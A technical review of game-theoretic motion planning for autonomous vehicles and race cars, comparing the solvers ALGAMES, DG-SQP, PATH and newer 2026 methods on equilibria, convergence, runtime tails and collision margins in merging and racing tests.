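# Knowing versus learning the other player's behaviour in game-theoretic motion planning: information, runtime and collision safety

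## What a game-solving planner has to know about the other player

Game-theoretic motion planning chooses a path for a robot or vehicle among others that react to it. The planner treats every vehicle as a player with its own goal and limits on how it can move, then searches for a set of motions in which no player could do better by changing only its own motion. The usual test cases are merging, lane changes and racing, though similar methods have been applied to small aircraft and to robots in crowds. The planner needs a model of the other players to calculate what they will do. A programmer can supply that model in a simulation, but nobody supplies it on a road, and planners differ a good deal in how they make up for the missing information.

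The *ego player* is the vehicle that runs the planner. The *other player*, or opponent, is whoever shares its space, hostile or not.

When the ego car merges from a ramp, it needs the same piece of road as a car already in the lane. The traditional design forecasts the other car's motion first and then plans the ego car's. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2019) describes such a planner as treating other agents as immutable obstacles. The other driver might ease off once the ego car began to edge over, but a forecast made before the ego plan exists cannot contain that reaction. The forecast then shows no gap, and the ego car waits at the end of the ramp. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the frozen robot, every path to the goal looks unsafe, so the robot stops. It is worse when the forecast shows a gap but the other driver speeds up to close it while the ego car is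 already moving over.

*Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) tested a game-solving planner against a baseline on a simulated ramp merge. The baseline used model predictive control (MPC), which plans over a short horizon, executes the first step and plans again. It assumed that every other car would keep its current velocity, and it collided in 28 of 100 trials with three cars on the road, 44 with five and 43 with seven. The game-solving planner, which estimated the other drivers' preferences as it went, collided in 0, 0 and 1. The comparison somewhat favours the game-solving planner, because the simulated drivers' behaviour also came from solving a game with hidden parameters, so they reacted exactly as that planner assumes people do.

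*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a less lopsided comparison. It takes a planner that ranks candidate paths against constant-velocity forecasts and re-ranks those paths with a game calculation built on a learned predictor. On 30 lane-change scenes, with traffic driven by a learned imitation of human drivers, the score rose from 63.40 to 70.03. On a much larger set of mostly routine scenes, it fell from 88.53 to 87.36. The re-ranking added a better predictor as well as the game, so the lane-change gain cannot be attributed to the game alone. Still, modelling reactions seems to help where other drivers have a reason to react, while a constant-velocity forecast does about as well in routine driving.

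### The game and its equilibria

A *dynamic game* puts the interaction into equations. In the notation of Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, player $i$ has a state $x_{i,k}$ at time step $k$ (position, heading, speed) and a control $u_{i,k}$ (acceleration, steering). The dynamics carry one state to the next:

$$x_{i,k+1} = f_i(x_{i,k}, u_{i,k}).$$

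Player $i$'s plan, $Z_i$, consists of its states and controls over the whole horizon. Each player has a cost $J_i(Z_1, Z_2)$ that may depend on both plans. For example, the cost of a racing driver who aims to finish ahead depends on the other driver's plan as well. Some constraints are private, such as a steering limit, and restrict one player's plan whatever the other does. The others are shared and involve both plans. The standard example is a minimum distance between the cars at every step.

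Player $i$'s *best response* is the permitted plan that minimises its objective when the other player's plan is held fixed. When each plan is a best response to the other, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. If the players share constraints, the pair is called a *generalized Nash equilibrium* (GNE), because the plans permitted to each player depend on what the other has chosen.

Solvers for realistic vehicles usually find only a *local* equilibrium, in which neither player gains from a small change of plan. A merging car can go in front of the other car or behind it, and both manoeuvres can be local equilibria of the same game because no series of small, collision-free adjustments turns one into the other. Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* that a local equilibrium may not correspond to any global one. A driver might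 therefore abandon the equilibrium plan for a quite different manoeuvre that suits them better.

Even a simple game can have several equilibria. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) gives an example with two numbers and no motion. One player chooses $x$ and wants it close to 1, the other chooses $y$ and wants it close to 1/2, and $x + y$ may not exceed 1. The numbers can be read as lengths of a one-unit stretch of road. The players want 1.5 units in total, so at least one must give way, but the equilibrium conditions do not determine which one. Every split with $x$ between 1/2 and 1 and $y = 1 - x$ is an equilibrium, because neither player can take more without breaking the shared limit and neither gains by taking less.

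Most solvers pick one split by convention. They give both players the same multiplier, which acts as a weight on the shared constraint, and here the result is $x = 3/4$, $y = 1/4$. Liu and colleagues use the same convention and explain it as equal responsibility for avoiding a collision. But a human driver has not agreed to it. If the ego car takes its 3/4 and the other driver takes 1/2, they overlap by a quarter of the road, even though the ego planner had both objectives right. The convention can also lead to an odd equilibrium. In Pustilnik and Borrelli's one-step race, a car whose job is to block a rival drives forward out of the rival's way and leaves itself worse off, when staying put was also an equilibrium.

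Joint solvers use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions to find an equilibrium. Under these conditions, at a single planner's optimum, the constraints that the plan touches exactly balance the pull of the cost, and constraints with room to spare have no effect. A joint solver writes the conditions for every player, each with respect to that player's own plan only, and solves them all together. A solution is only a candidate equilibrium, but a further check on curvature can confirm that it is a local equilibrium.

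"Open-loop" has two meanings in this literature, one for equilibria and one for experiments. In an *open-loop* equilibrium, players observe only the starting state and commit to a whole sequence of controls, while in a *feedback* equilibrium they observe the current state at each step before choosing a control. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) defines both. Engle and colleagues attribute the popularity of open-loop equilibria to the amount of computation needed to find equilibria. In experiments, an open-loop test evaluates one computed plan as it stands, while a closed-loop test executes the start of the plan, observes what happened and plans again. Either kind of equilibrium can be used in either kind of test. Le Cleac'h and colleagues, for example, compute open-loop equilibria but re-solve 151 times in three seconds of simulated merging, which makes the driving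 closed-loop.

To write down the stack of conditions, a solver needs the other player's dynamics $f_2$, objective $J_2$, constraints and current state. Rabbani and colleagues take the dynamics as common knowledge, arguing that the same physics governs every vehicle and that observed trajectories reveal the details. I think most engineers would accept this for a car, but it is much harder to justify for a pedestrian. Sensors measure the current state with noise, so Liu and colleagues estimate it along with everything else. Shared constraints are at least roughly known, since both players are supposed to respect them. The ego player cannot look up the other player's objective or private constraints, such as how much a driver minds braking or how close is too close.

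### Two cars, one step

Rabbani and colleagues shrink the problem to a single time step. Two cars stand at position 0 on a line and each picks one velocity. The ego car's goal is at 1 and the other car's is at −1. Each pays for missing its goal, for speed, and for any departure of the final gap between them from 0.5. With the weights filled in, the costs are

$$J_1 = \tfrac12 (v_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 v_1^2 + (v_1 - v_2 - \tfrac12)^2,$$

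$$J_2 = \tfrac12 (v_2 + 1)^2 + \tfrac12 v_2^2 + (v_1 - v_2 - \tfrac12)^2.$$

There are no constraints, so the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The last term penalizes a gap that is too wide or too narrow. Without it, each car would drive at 0.5 towards its goal and they would finish 1 apart; with these numbers, it draws them closer together. The example therefore has little to do with avoiding collisions, but it serves its purpose because each car's best choice depends on the other's.

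**Joint solution.** Differentiate each cost with respect to that car's own velocity and set the result to zero:

$$4v_1 - 2v_2 = 2, \qquad -2v_1 + 4v_2 = -2.$$

The answer is $v_1 = 1/3$, $v_2 = -1/3$, and each car pays about 0.306.

A fixed forecast does worse. If the ego planner predicts that the other car will stay put, $v_2 = 0$, its best choice is $v_1 = 0.5$. The other car then responds with $v_2 = -0.25$, and the ego car incurs a loss of 0.3125. A forecast of $v_2 = -1/3$ would have produced the right plan, but finding that number requires solving the game.

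**Iterated best response (IBR)** reaches the same point by having the cars take turns. If $v_1$ starts at 0, the other car's best response is −0.5, and the ego car's best response to that is 0.25. Another round gives −0.375 and then 0.3125. The ego car's distance from 1/3 falls from 1/3 to 1/12 to 1/48. Each round closes three quarters of the remaining distance because each car moves half as far as the other just did, which leaves a quarter after both have moved. Stronger coupling slows convergence. Raising the weight on the gap from 2 to 18 makes each car move nine tenths as far as the other, so a round closes only 19 per cent of the distance. In a real planning problem, every turn is a full trajectory optimization, and with nonlinear dynamics and constraints there is no general guarantee that the process converges.

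**Response map.** The second of the two equations, rearranged, gives the other car's best response to any ego velocity:

$$v_2 = \frac{v_1 - 1}{2}.$$

Solving this together with the ego car's own condition, $4v_1 - 2v_2 = 2$, again gives $v_1 = 1/3$ and $v_2 = -1/3$. The ego planner no longer needs $J_2$, only the map, so a map learned from data is attractive. The planner must first derive the ego car's condition by differentiating $J_1$ with $v_2$ held fixed, and only then add the map as a separate equation.

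Substituting the map into $J_1$ before minimizing changes the answer. The gap term becomes $(v_1/2)^2$, and the minimum moves to $v_1 = 0.4$, with the other car at −0.3. This is the *leader's* answer, or Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the ego car commits first and expects the other car to adapt. The objective values are now 0.300 for the ego car and 0.330 for the other car. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the other car stayed at −0.3, the ego car would do better at 0.35.

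If the other driver does adapt, the ego car does better by leading. But if both drivers think they lead, they choose 0.4 and −0.4, and each has a cost of 0.35, which is higher than either would have at the Nash solution or as a follower. Le Cleac'h and colleagues show a traffic example in which a slow car, as leader, cuts in front of a fast one because the leader always has the right of way. A planner also acts as leader if it feeds its own candidate plan to a predictor and then optimizes through the prediction. It then assumes that the other car will yield, whether or not its designers intended this.

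### Levels of access

Game-solving planners differ in the information they use about the other player while they run. ALGAMES, the solver by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, has the full model of every player. Liu and colleagues assume the form of the objective but estimate its parameters, such as a driver's preferred speed and lane, from observed motion. Finding objectives that explain motion as an equilibrium is called an *inverse game*. Rabbani and colleagues replace the objective with a learned response map, or surrogate.

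The fourth kind allows for the other player not following any predicted plan exactly. In *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026), each aircraft plans against an imagined adversary that can alter the other aircraft's controls within a fixed budget. A budget of zero gives the Nash equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) uses a penalty on deviation for the same purpose. It places the idea between ordinary game-theoretic control, which assumes the modelled objectives are correct, and robust control, which is designed for the worst case.

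| Level | What the planner holds about the other player | Where it can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective known | Dynamics, objective, constraints, current state | The real player has a different objective, or follows a different equilibrium | Le Cleac'h and colleagues |
| Objective inferred | Dynamics, constraints and the form of the objective; estimates of its parameters | The form is wrong, or the estimate arrives too late | Liu and colleagues |
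| Response learned | Dynamics, current state and a map fitted to past interactions | The situation is unlike the training data | Rabbani and colleagues |
| Deviation merely bounded | A nominal game model and a limit on departures from its plan | The real departure exceeds the limit | Qin and colleagues |

The method in the last row, by Qin and colleagues, still needs costs and dynamics to compute the plan from which the adversary deviates. It therefore needs no less information than the methods in the other rows, but it relies less on the plan being accurate.

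### Three measures

*Success rate* is the share of trials in which the solver reports a solution. A solver can fail because it finds no plan that satisfies the constraints or runs out of iterations. Success means that the solver has solved its equations, which does not guarantee a collision-free plan. In the racing tests by Rabbani and colleagues, every solver compared returned some "successful" plans that broke the safety distance.

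*Collision margin* catches those cases. It is the smallest distance between the players along the plan, minus the required safety distance:

$$\min_k \|p_{1,k} - p_{2,k}\| - d_{\text{safe}},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is player $i$'s position at step $k$. A negative value means a violation. What a value of zero means depends on the vehicles. Rabbani and colleagues require 0.25 m between reference points on model cars with a wheelbase of 0.26 m, so two cars nose to tail at exactly that distance would overlap. And in an open-loop test the opponent's positions come from the computed plan, so the margin says nothing about an opponent who does something else.

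The *runtime tail* is the slow end of the solve times, usually measured by the 95th percentile (p95), the time within which 95 per cent of solves finish. The mean is a poor substitute because a controller has to deliver a command every cycle. A fast solve in one cycle does not make up for a slow one in the next, and a late command acts on a state that has already changed.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed solve times for a driving planner that replans ten times a second and so has 100 ms per cycle. The planner uses constant-velocity forecasts and solves no game. Over 28,131 solves, the median was 28.4 ms and the mean 77.6 ms, both inside the limit. The 95th percentile was 230 ms, so at ten cycles a second a solve takes at least that long every two seconds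 on average. The 99th percentile was 1.08 s and the worst case 5.74 s. The slow solves cluster in the hardest scenes, where a late plan does the most harm. A 90 ms limit on solver time cut the worst case to 104 ms but stopped 11.9 per cent of solves early with an unfinished answer.

Typical times can rank two controllers in the wrong order. In the simulations of *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026), the version with a motor model had a higher median command time (2.33 ms against 1.97 ms) but a lower 99th-percentile solver time (28.3 ms against 100.3 ms). The missed deadlines came from solves that needed many iterations, and changing the processor made little difference.

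A good percentile runtime does not guarantee that a controller will meet its deadlines either. *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (2026) reports trials that ended early because of overruns, although the 99th percentile was within the 16.67 ms budget. Two late commands in a row were enough to stop a trial. For game solvers, percentiles also have to be read alongside the success rate, because they may exclude failed runs. Rabbani and colleagues, for example, compute their p95 over successful runs only, so a solver that gives up on hard cases can have a lower p95 than one that solves them.

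## Full access to both players: ALGAMES and DG-SQP in merging and racing

If a solver has the other player's full model and still fails to find a plan, the problem is in the computation. Full-information solvers therefore show how hard these games are to solve even when nothing about the opponent is uncertain. The difficulty depends heavily on the road. These solvers merge three cars on a straight highway almost every time, but they often fail on a tight bend.

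### How ALGAMES solves a game

Le Cleac'h and colleagues designed ALGAMES to improve on iterated best response, which may need many rounds, and on *iLQGames*, a 2019 solver that treats the players together. iLQGames approximates the game around the current plan with a simpler one that has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It moves the plan towards the simpler game's closed-form solution, then repeats. It handles constraints poorly, because a minimum distance between cars can enter only as a penalty in each player's cost, and someone has to choose the size of that penalty. The cars overlap if the penalty is too small, and the solver converges slowly if it is too large.

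ALGAMES adjusts the penalty itself. Let $X$ stand for the states of all players over the whole horizon and $U$ for all their controls. The equation $D(X,U)=0$ expresses the dynamics, and $C(X,U)\le 0$ collects the collision and road-edge constraints. Each player $i$ then has a function

$$L_i = J_i + \mu_i^\top D + \lambda^\top C + \tfrac12\, C^\top I_\rho\, C.$$

The multipliers $\mu_i$ weight violations of the laws of motion, and $\lambda$ weights violations of the constraints. The last term is a quadratic penalty of weight $\rho$, which drops out for any constraint that has room to spare and a multiplier of zero. Adding multiplier-weighted constraints to a cost gives a Lagrangian, and the quadratic penalty makes this one an *augmented* Lagrangian.

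The solver runs two nested loops. In the inner loop it holds $\lambda$ and $\rho$ fixed. It differentiates each $L_i$ with respect to the states and player $i$'s own controls, and requires the result to be zero. Stacking these conditions for all players and adding $D=0$ gives one system of equations, $G(y)=0$, whose unknowns $y$ are the states, the controls and the $\mu_i$. This is the stacked KKT system, with the constraints folded into the price and penalty terms. Newton's method treats $G$ as linear near the current guess and jumps to where the linear version would be zero:

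$$\delta y = -H^{-1} G, \qquad H = \nabla_y G.$$

If the full jump does not shrink $G$ enough, the solver tries a shorter one. Once the inner loop has converged, the outer loop raises the price of every violated constraint and multiplies the penalty weight by ten:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \rho\, C), \qquad \rho \leftarrow 10\,\rho.$$

The road-sharing game from the previous section, in which $x+y$ may not exceed 1, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the players minimize $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(y-\tfrac12)^2$, and the multiplier and penalty weight start at $\lambda=0$ and $\rho=1$. The first inner solve gives $x=0.833$ and $y=0.333$, an overlap of 0.167. Then $\lambda$ rises to 0.167 and $\rho$ to 10, and the next solve reduces the overlap to 0.008. After one more round the overlap is 0.00004, $\lambda$ is almost exactly 1/4, and the players are at 3/4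 and 1/4. With a fixed penalty and no multiplier, the same accuracy would require $\rho$ to be more than 6,000.

In this example, both players' multipliers start at zero and receive the same updates, so they stay equal. This is the source of the equal-multiplier convention. ALGAMES does not compare the resulting equilibrium with the others that the shared constraint allows.

The computation for each Newton step grows in proportion to the horizon and with the cube of the number of players. A round of iterated best response takes less computation, which grows only in proportion to the number of players, but it needs more rounds. In a test with collision penalties, Le Cleac'h and colleagues found ALGAMES four to ten times faster at typical accuracy. ALGAMES is also not guaranteed to find an equilibrium from an arbitrary starting guess.

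### The ramp merge

The main test of ALGAMES puts two cars on a highway and a third on the ramp, which must merge between them. Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran it from 1,000 random starts, shifting the cars by up to 1 m, their speeds by up to 3 per cent and their headings by up to 2.5 degrees. ALGAMES solved 96 per cent of the samples in under 0.2 s. It failed to converge on five samples and iLQGames on three, so the two were about equally reliable. ALGAMES was faster, averaging 110 ms and 9 iterations, against 350 ms and 41 iterations for iLQGames.

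These starts are all small variations on one scene, and the comparison changes with the scene. In a separate timing test with 100 runs per case, ALGAMES took 89 ms for three merging cars and 860 ms for four, while iLQGames took 197 ms and 705 ms. At an intersection, ALGAMES was faster with two, three and four players. iLQGames reached the required accuracy in the two- and four-player intersection cases only after Le Cleac'h and colleagues raised its penalty tenfold, which slowed it down. ALGAMES used the same settings in every scene. Because a car can meet a merge and an intersection on the same trip, working without retuning matters more than the difference in speed on any one scene.

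The failures typically come from ALGAMES's initial guess, in which all control inputs are zero. If a fast car starts behind a slow one, this guess has it drive straight through the slow car. To separate the two paths, the solver would have to push a car far off the road for a few iterations, but the road-edge penalties discourage this, so it gets stuck with the cars overlapping. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest starting several solves in parallel from different guesses.

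In closed-loop driving, ALGAMES has to replan continuously. In 100 simulated merges of three seconds each, with noise in the vehicle motion, an update took 14 ms on average, or 69 updates a second. The usual statement that ALGAMES runs at over 60 Hz refers only to this average. The standard deviation was 72 ms, five times the mean. Since solve times cannot be negative, these two figures imply that at least one update took more than a third of a second. Le Cleac'h and colleagues report no percentiles, so it is unclear how often updates were that slow.

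ALGAMES performed well in closed-loop merging. In a harder scene with three cars already on the highway, a car using a planner with constant-velocity forecasts waited on the ramp for all three to pass in 85 per cent of 100 simulations. With ALGAMES, the car merged ahead of at least one of them in 96 per cent.

All this assumes what Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe as a relatively good estimate of the other drivers' objectives, which they suggest could come from observing how those drivers move. In the first version of their paper, they tested a wrong estimate. A car approaches a crosswalk expecting a pedestrian to walk faster than the pedestrian does. The pedestrian crosses at constant speed and is not playing a game. The car never corrects its estimate, but it replans from the pedestrian's actual position each time, and it slows sharply and steers around the pedestrian. The result is encouraging,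 but it comes from a single scene in which the error showed early and the car had room to brake. The longer, later version of the paper omits this test.

### DG-SQP and the lopsided matrix

Racing is harder than merging because the cars run close together, the track bends, and each driver wants the other to lose. In *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, Zhu and Borrelli (2022) built a solver for this setting called dynamic game sequential quadratic programming (DG-SQP).

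A quadratic program (QP) minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints, and long-established software solves it reliably. Sequential quadratic programming solves a harder problem through a series of QPs, each approximating the problem around the latest guess. DG-SQP first removes the states by writing everything in terms of the controls. Each iteration then solves one QP for the changes to all players' controls together. Both DG-SQP and ALGAMES require the players to have the same multiplier on a shared constraint. DG-SQP differs by including a linear version of every constraint in each QP, so each step is at least directed toward a plan without collisions.

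Fitting a game into a single QP distorts the game, because a QP describes one decision-maker with one cost. The curvature of a single cost forms a symmetric matrix, so the effect of $v_2$ on the slope in $v_1$ equals the effect of $v_1$ on the slope in $v_2$. In a game, the first effect comes from player 1's cost and the second from player 2's, so the two can differ.

The two-car example from the previous section shows both cases. There, both cars cared equally about the gap between them, and the matrix was symmetric:

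$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now suppose that the other car stops caring about the gap and the ego car still does. The other car's row loses its coupling:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Newton's method works with $L$ as it is and, since the equations here are linear, lands on the equilibrium $(0.25, -0.5)$ in one step. DG-SQP needs a symmetric matrix for its QP, so it averages $L$ with its transpose:

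$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from $(0,0)$, the averaged version goes to $(0.43, -0.29)$ and then to $(0.29, -0.57)$, cutting the error by a factor of seven every two steps. It takes a roundabout path but still reaches the solution, because the conditions it checks at the end are the true ones. This slower convergence is the general pattern. Near a solution, Newton's method roughly squares the error at each step (quadratic convergence). For DG-SQP, Zhu and Borrelli prove only that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor (linear convergence), and only from a start close enough to the equilibrium. The approximation gets worse as the matrix becomes more lopsided. DG-SQP also replaces any negative curvature in $B$ with zero, so that the QP has a definite minimum to find.

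When the matrix is symmetric everywhere, the game is a *potential game*, meaning that a single function changes by the same amount as a player's cost whenever that player alone changes plan. In the original two-car example, this function is the sum of both cars' private terms plus one copy of the gap term. Minimizing it gives $1/3$ and $-1/3$, the Nash equilibrium. Solvers for potential games are fast because they can solve an ordinary optimization problem like this one, but many games are not potential games. In the 2022 racing cost, an arctangent of the final gap between the cars enters the two players' costs with opposite signs, so the off-diagonal entries are negatives of each other instead of equal.

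### Keeping the steps under control

Far from a solution, a full step can make matters worse, and a solver needs some way to tell. An ordinary optimizer checks whether the cost has gone down. In a game one player's cost may rise as the other's falls, and the plan that minimizes their sum need not be an equilibrium. DG-SQP therefore uses a *merit function* that measures how far the current guess is from satisfying the equilibrium conditions:

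$$\phi = \tfrac12 \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|_2^2 + \mu \,\|C - s\|_1 .$$

The first term is the size of the players' stacked gradients, each taken with respect to that player's own controls. It is zero when no player can gain from a small change in its controls. In the second term, $s$ cancels the constraints that are satisfied, so only violations count. The weight $\mu$ here is unrelated to the Lagrange multipliers in ALGAMES.

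If the matrix is asymmetric enough, $\phi$ can rise along a step that leads towards the equilibrium. A line search that required $\phi$ to fall at every step would shorten such steps to almost nothing, so DG-SQP uses a *non-monotone* line search. It takes several full steps without checking $\phi$, then checks whether $\phi$ has fallen since the last good point. If it has not, the solver shortens the step. If that fails too, it returns to the last good point and tries a shorter step from there.

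Zhu and Borrelli tested these two parts on a deliberately lopsided game in which the car in front tries to block the car behind by matching its sideways position, and the car behind has no such goal. With both parts, the median leftover gradient over 200 starts was 0.0009, just within the tolerance for a solution. With a standard line search and an older merit function, it was 19.76, far above the tolerance.

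*A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (Zhu and Borrelli, 2024), an extended version of the work aimed at autonomous racing, introduces the third safeguard, regularization. The solver adds a multiple of the identity matrix to $B$, which shortens the steps, and reduces the multiple as it makes progress. Without regularization, none of 100 test starts converged. With a constant multiple, only one of the values tried gave a reasonable success rate. With a decaying multiple, the solver succeeded in more than 80 per cent of tests across a fairly wide range of settings.

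The same paper removes the other parts one at a time, again using 100 starts and 25-step plans. The full solver found a solution from 94 of the starts. It found one from 89 when the sum of the players' costs replaced the merit function, and from 35 with an ordinary line search. So letting the merit function rise for a while matters far more than the choice of merit function.

The small loss from changing the merit function may have to do with the racing cost, which changed in 2024. Each car's cost now penalises control effort, rewards its own final progress and penalises the other car's. I think the resulting game is a potential game, although Zhu and Borrelli argue that potential games cannot capture such zero-sum terms. The other car's progress depends only on its own controls, so once its plan is held fixed, the term is a constant and drops out of the ego car's decision. The cars then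 affect each other only through the collision constraint, which contributes a symmetric term when they share a multiplier. The matrix is therefore symmetric, as the definition of a potential game requires. This means the 2024 races do not test the solver on an asymmetric matrix, though their bends, close quarters and long horizons still make them hard to solve.

### More curvature, longer horizons

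On the ramp merge, DG-SQP converged in 99.3 per cent of 1,000 trials, compared with the 99.5 per cent that Le Cleac'h and colleagues had published for ALGAMES. DG-SQP was also slower, averaging 0.46 s, which Zhu and Borrelli attribute mainly to their use of Python, whereas ALGAMES runs in Julia, a compiled language.

To test how a bend affects the solvers, Zhu and Borrelli raced two cars through turns of 45, 75 and 90 degrees, with plans of 10 to 25 steps of 0.1 seconds each. They ran 200 starts for each combination of turn angle and plan length. The table gives the number solved, with DG-SQP first and ALGAMES second.

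| Turn | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 200 / 200 | 199 / 199 | 199 / 189 | 185 / 172 |
| 75° | 200 / 200 | 199 / 192 | 195 / 180 | 169 / 136 |
| 90° | 200 / 198 | 197 / 193 | 193 / 167 | 172 / 142 |

Both solvers handle one-second plans easily on any of these turns. With plans of two and a half seconds, both fail noticeably often, and on the sharpest turn ALGAMES fails on 58 of 200 starts and DG-SQP on 28. On a full racetrack with 15-step plans, DG-SQP solved 814 of 1,000 starts and ALGAMES solved 618. Zhu and Borrelli, who developed DG-SQP, wrote the Python version of ALGAMES used in these tests, and it may not be the best possible implementation. It did match the original's reliability on gentle turns, which suggests that the reimplementation isn't the cause of the drop on sharp ones.

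About two thirds of the ALGAMES failures on the turns were divergences, in which the values grew towards infinity. Every DG-SQP failure there was a run that reached the limit of 50 iterations, often while oscillating around a solution. Most of the plans from those DG-SQP runs still satisfied the collision and track constraints, unlike most of the plans from failed ALGAMES runs. The DG-SQP plans would therefore be much better for a car that has to act on an unfinished plan.

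The solver has full information about the opponent in all of these tests. Both cars have the same dynamics, the solver has both exact cost functions, and the opponent is a second block of equations in the same program, so it never acts independently. A solver that fails on one start in seven under these conditions will not do better with an improved model of the other driver. The failures are concentrated on the sections with the most curvature, where a racing car most needs a plan.

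### PATH and the choice of coordinates

PATH is a general-purpose solver from the 1990s for *complementarity problems*, in which one of two quantities must be zero. KKT conditions have this form because either a constraint is tight or its Lagrange multiplier is zero. Liu and colleagues used PATH in the merging planner described earlier, and Zhu and Borrelli regard it as the state of the art for open-loop games. At each iteration it solves linear systems, which takes less computation than solving QPs, and it has its own non-monotone line search.

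For the comparison, Zhu and Borrelli sampled 500 starting states on an L-shaped track for model cars. The cars start within 1.2 car lengths of each other, and their speeds differ by at most 25 per cent. Zhu and Borrelli also formulated the game in two coordinate systems.

The usual choice for racing is the *Frenet frame*, which gives a car's position as its distance $s$ along the centre line and its offset $e_y$ to the side. Progress and track edges then become very simple to express. The drawback is in the equation for progress:

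$$\dot s = \frac{v\cos(e_\psi + \beta)}{1 - e_y\,\kappa(s)},$$

where $v$ is speed, $e_\psi$ the car's heading relative to the track, $\beta$ the angle at which it slips sideways and $\kappa$ the curvature. If the car's offset reaches the centre of the bend's curvature, the denominator is zero and progress becomes infinite. No car needs to drive there. A solver's intermediate guesses can come close, though, and on a tight bend the centre of curvature is not far away.

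The alternative keeps ordinary $x$ and $y$ positions, which avoids a denominator that could reach zero, and adds a variable for progress along the track. A heavy penalty ties this variable to the car's true position along the track, and a limit on how fast it can change keeps it from jumping to a distant part of the track.

With 25-step plans, DG-SQP solved more than 85 per cent of the starts in the new coordinates. That was about 87 times its success rate in the Frenet frame, which must therefore have been around 1 per cent. PATH solved about a sixth as many starts as DG-SQP in the new coordinates. Changing the coordinates therefore made a far larger difference than changing the solver, with the same cars, track and competing goals.

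The new coordinates do not help every solver, however. When Zhu and Borrelli replaced the simple car model with one that includes tyre forces, DG-SQP still gained more than threefold from the new coordinates, but PATH did severely worse. In one example, PATH started from a plan that satisfied all the constraints and ended with one that did not. On a hairpin of the Formula 1 track in Austin, with a full-size race car, DG-SQP solved 77 of 100 starts and PATH solved fewer than a third as many.

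Changing coordinates this way also changes the game slightly, because the extra progress variable is only approximate. With plans of 15 steps, the equilibria of the two versions were usually close. Even where they differed most among the cases Zhu and Borrelli examined, the cars finished in the same order in both versions.

DG-SQP is reliable but slow. Some of its successful solves on the Austin hairpin took up to two minutes. Zhu and Borrelli expect that even a faster programming language would not make it possible to solve these long-horizon problems in real time, because the QPs themselves are slow to solve. They suggest using DG-SQP offline to generate examples for training a faster planner. In 2026, Rabbani and colleagues used DG-SQP as a full-information comparison for such a planner in racing tests.

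### Joint solving and sampling in 2026

A solution of the KKT conditions is only a candidate equilibrium because the conditions require every slope to be zero, which is true at the top of a hill as well as at the bottom of a valley. For example, a car may be directly behind a slower one in the middle of the track. By symmetry, moving slightly left or slightly right would help the driver equally, so the slope is zero even though the driver would be better off going either way. A solver that stops there has found a *saddle point* but will still report success.

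*Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (Zhang and Tsiotras, September 2026) presents a solver that steers away from such points. It splits the game's matrix into a symmetric part, which contains the curvature, and an antisymmetric part, which contains the conflict between the players. It factors the symmetric part to expose its negative curvature, flips the negative signs to positive, and then adds back the antisymmetric part, which DG-SQP discards. The solver repeats this factorization at every iteration, but each one takes only about 1/27 of the arithmetic of a full eigenvalue calculation. If the conflict between the players is strong enough, it can still hold the solver at a saddle point.

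In simulated highway merges with two to eight cars, the correction made the solver converge slightly less often but find more true local equilibria, both in number and as a share of its answers. Convergence and the share of true equilibria both fell as the number of cars rose. Zhang and Tsiotras report that the solver is more than four times faster than their previous one, RD3G, but they did not compare it with ALGAMES or DG-SQP.

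Zhang and Tsiotras also ran their solver on six miniature race cars. Two copies run at the same time, one starting from a guess with no control input and the other from a simulated lap that ignores the other cars. Le Cleac'h and colleagues had recommended a similar approach for tangled starting guesses. Zhang and Tsiotras avoid the common practice of starting from the previous plan, because a car can then keep trying to squeeze through a closing gap when the way past is on the other side. Planning took 120 ms on average, and a simpler controller followed the plan 100 times a second between updates. They give no figure for the slow cases. The method assumes that every player's dynamics and costs are common knowledge, which was true in the experiment because the planner controlled all the cars.

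*SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) gains speed by sampling instead of solving the equations. It returns to iterated best response but replaces each trajectory optimization with random sampling on a graphics processor. For each car, the planner generates 128 variations on the current controls and simulates them all over 1.2 s. It discards those that leave the track or come too close to another car, then keeps the one with the best objective value. If no variation satisfies both constraints, it takes the one with the smallest violation. The planner runs two such rounds for every car, then computes the ego car's final response to the others' latest plans.

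Because the planner does a fixed amount of work, its runtime is roughly constant. Planning took 95 ms on average and 102 ms at worst, the shortest runtime tail of any planner in this section. A version of iterated best response that solves an MPC problem at each turn took 1.9 s on average and 4.2 s at worst. However, the faster planner runs two rounds of sampling without testing for convergence, so its result may not be an equilibrium.

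Li and colleagues ran 42 simulated trials on seven tracks, with the ego car starting last against two opponents. It made more progress than both opponents in 40 trials, all without a collision. The MPC version won 36, but only two of those wins were collision-free.

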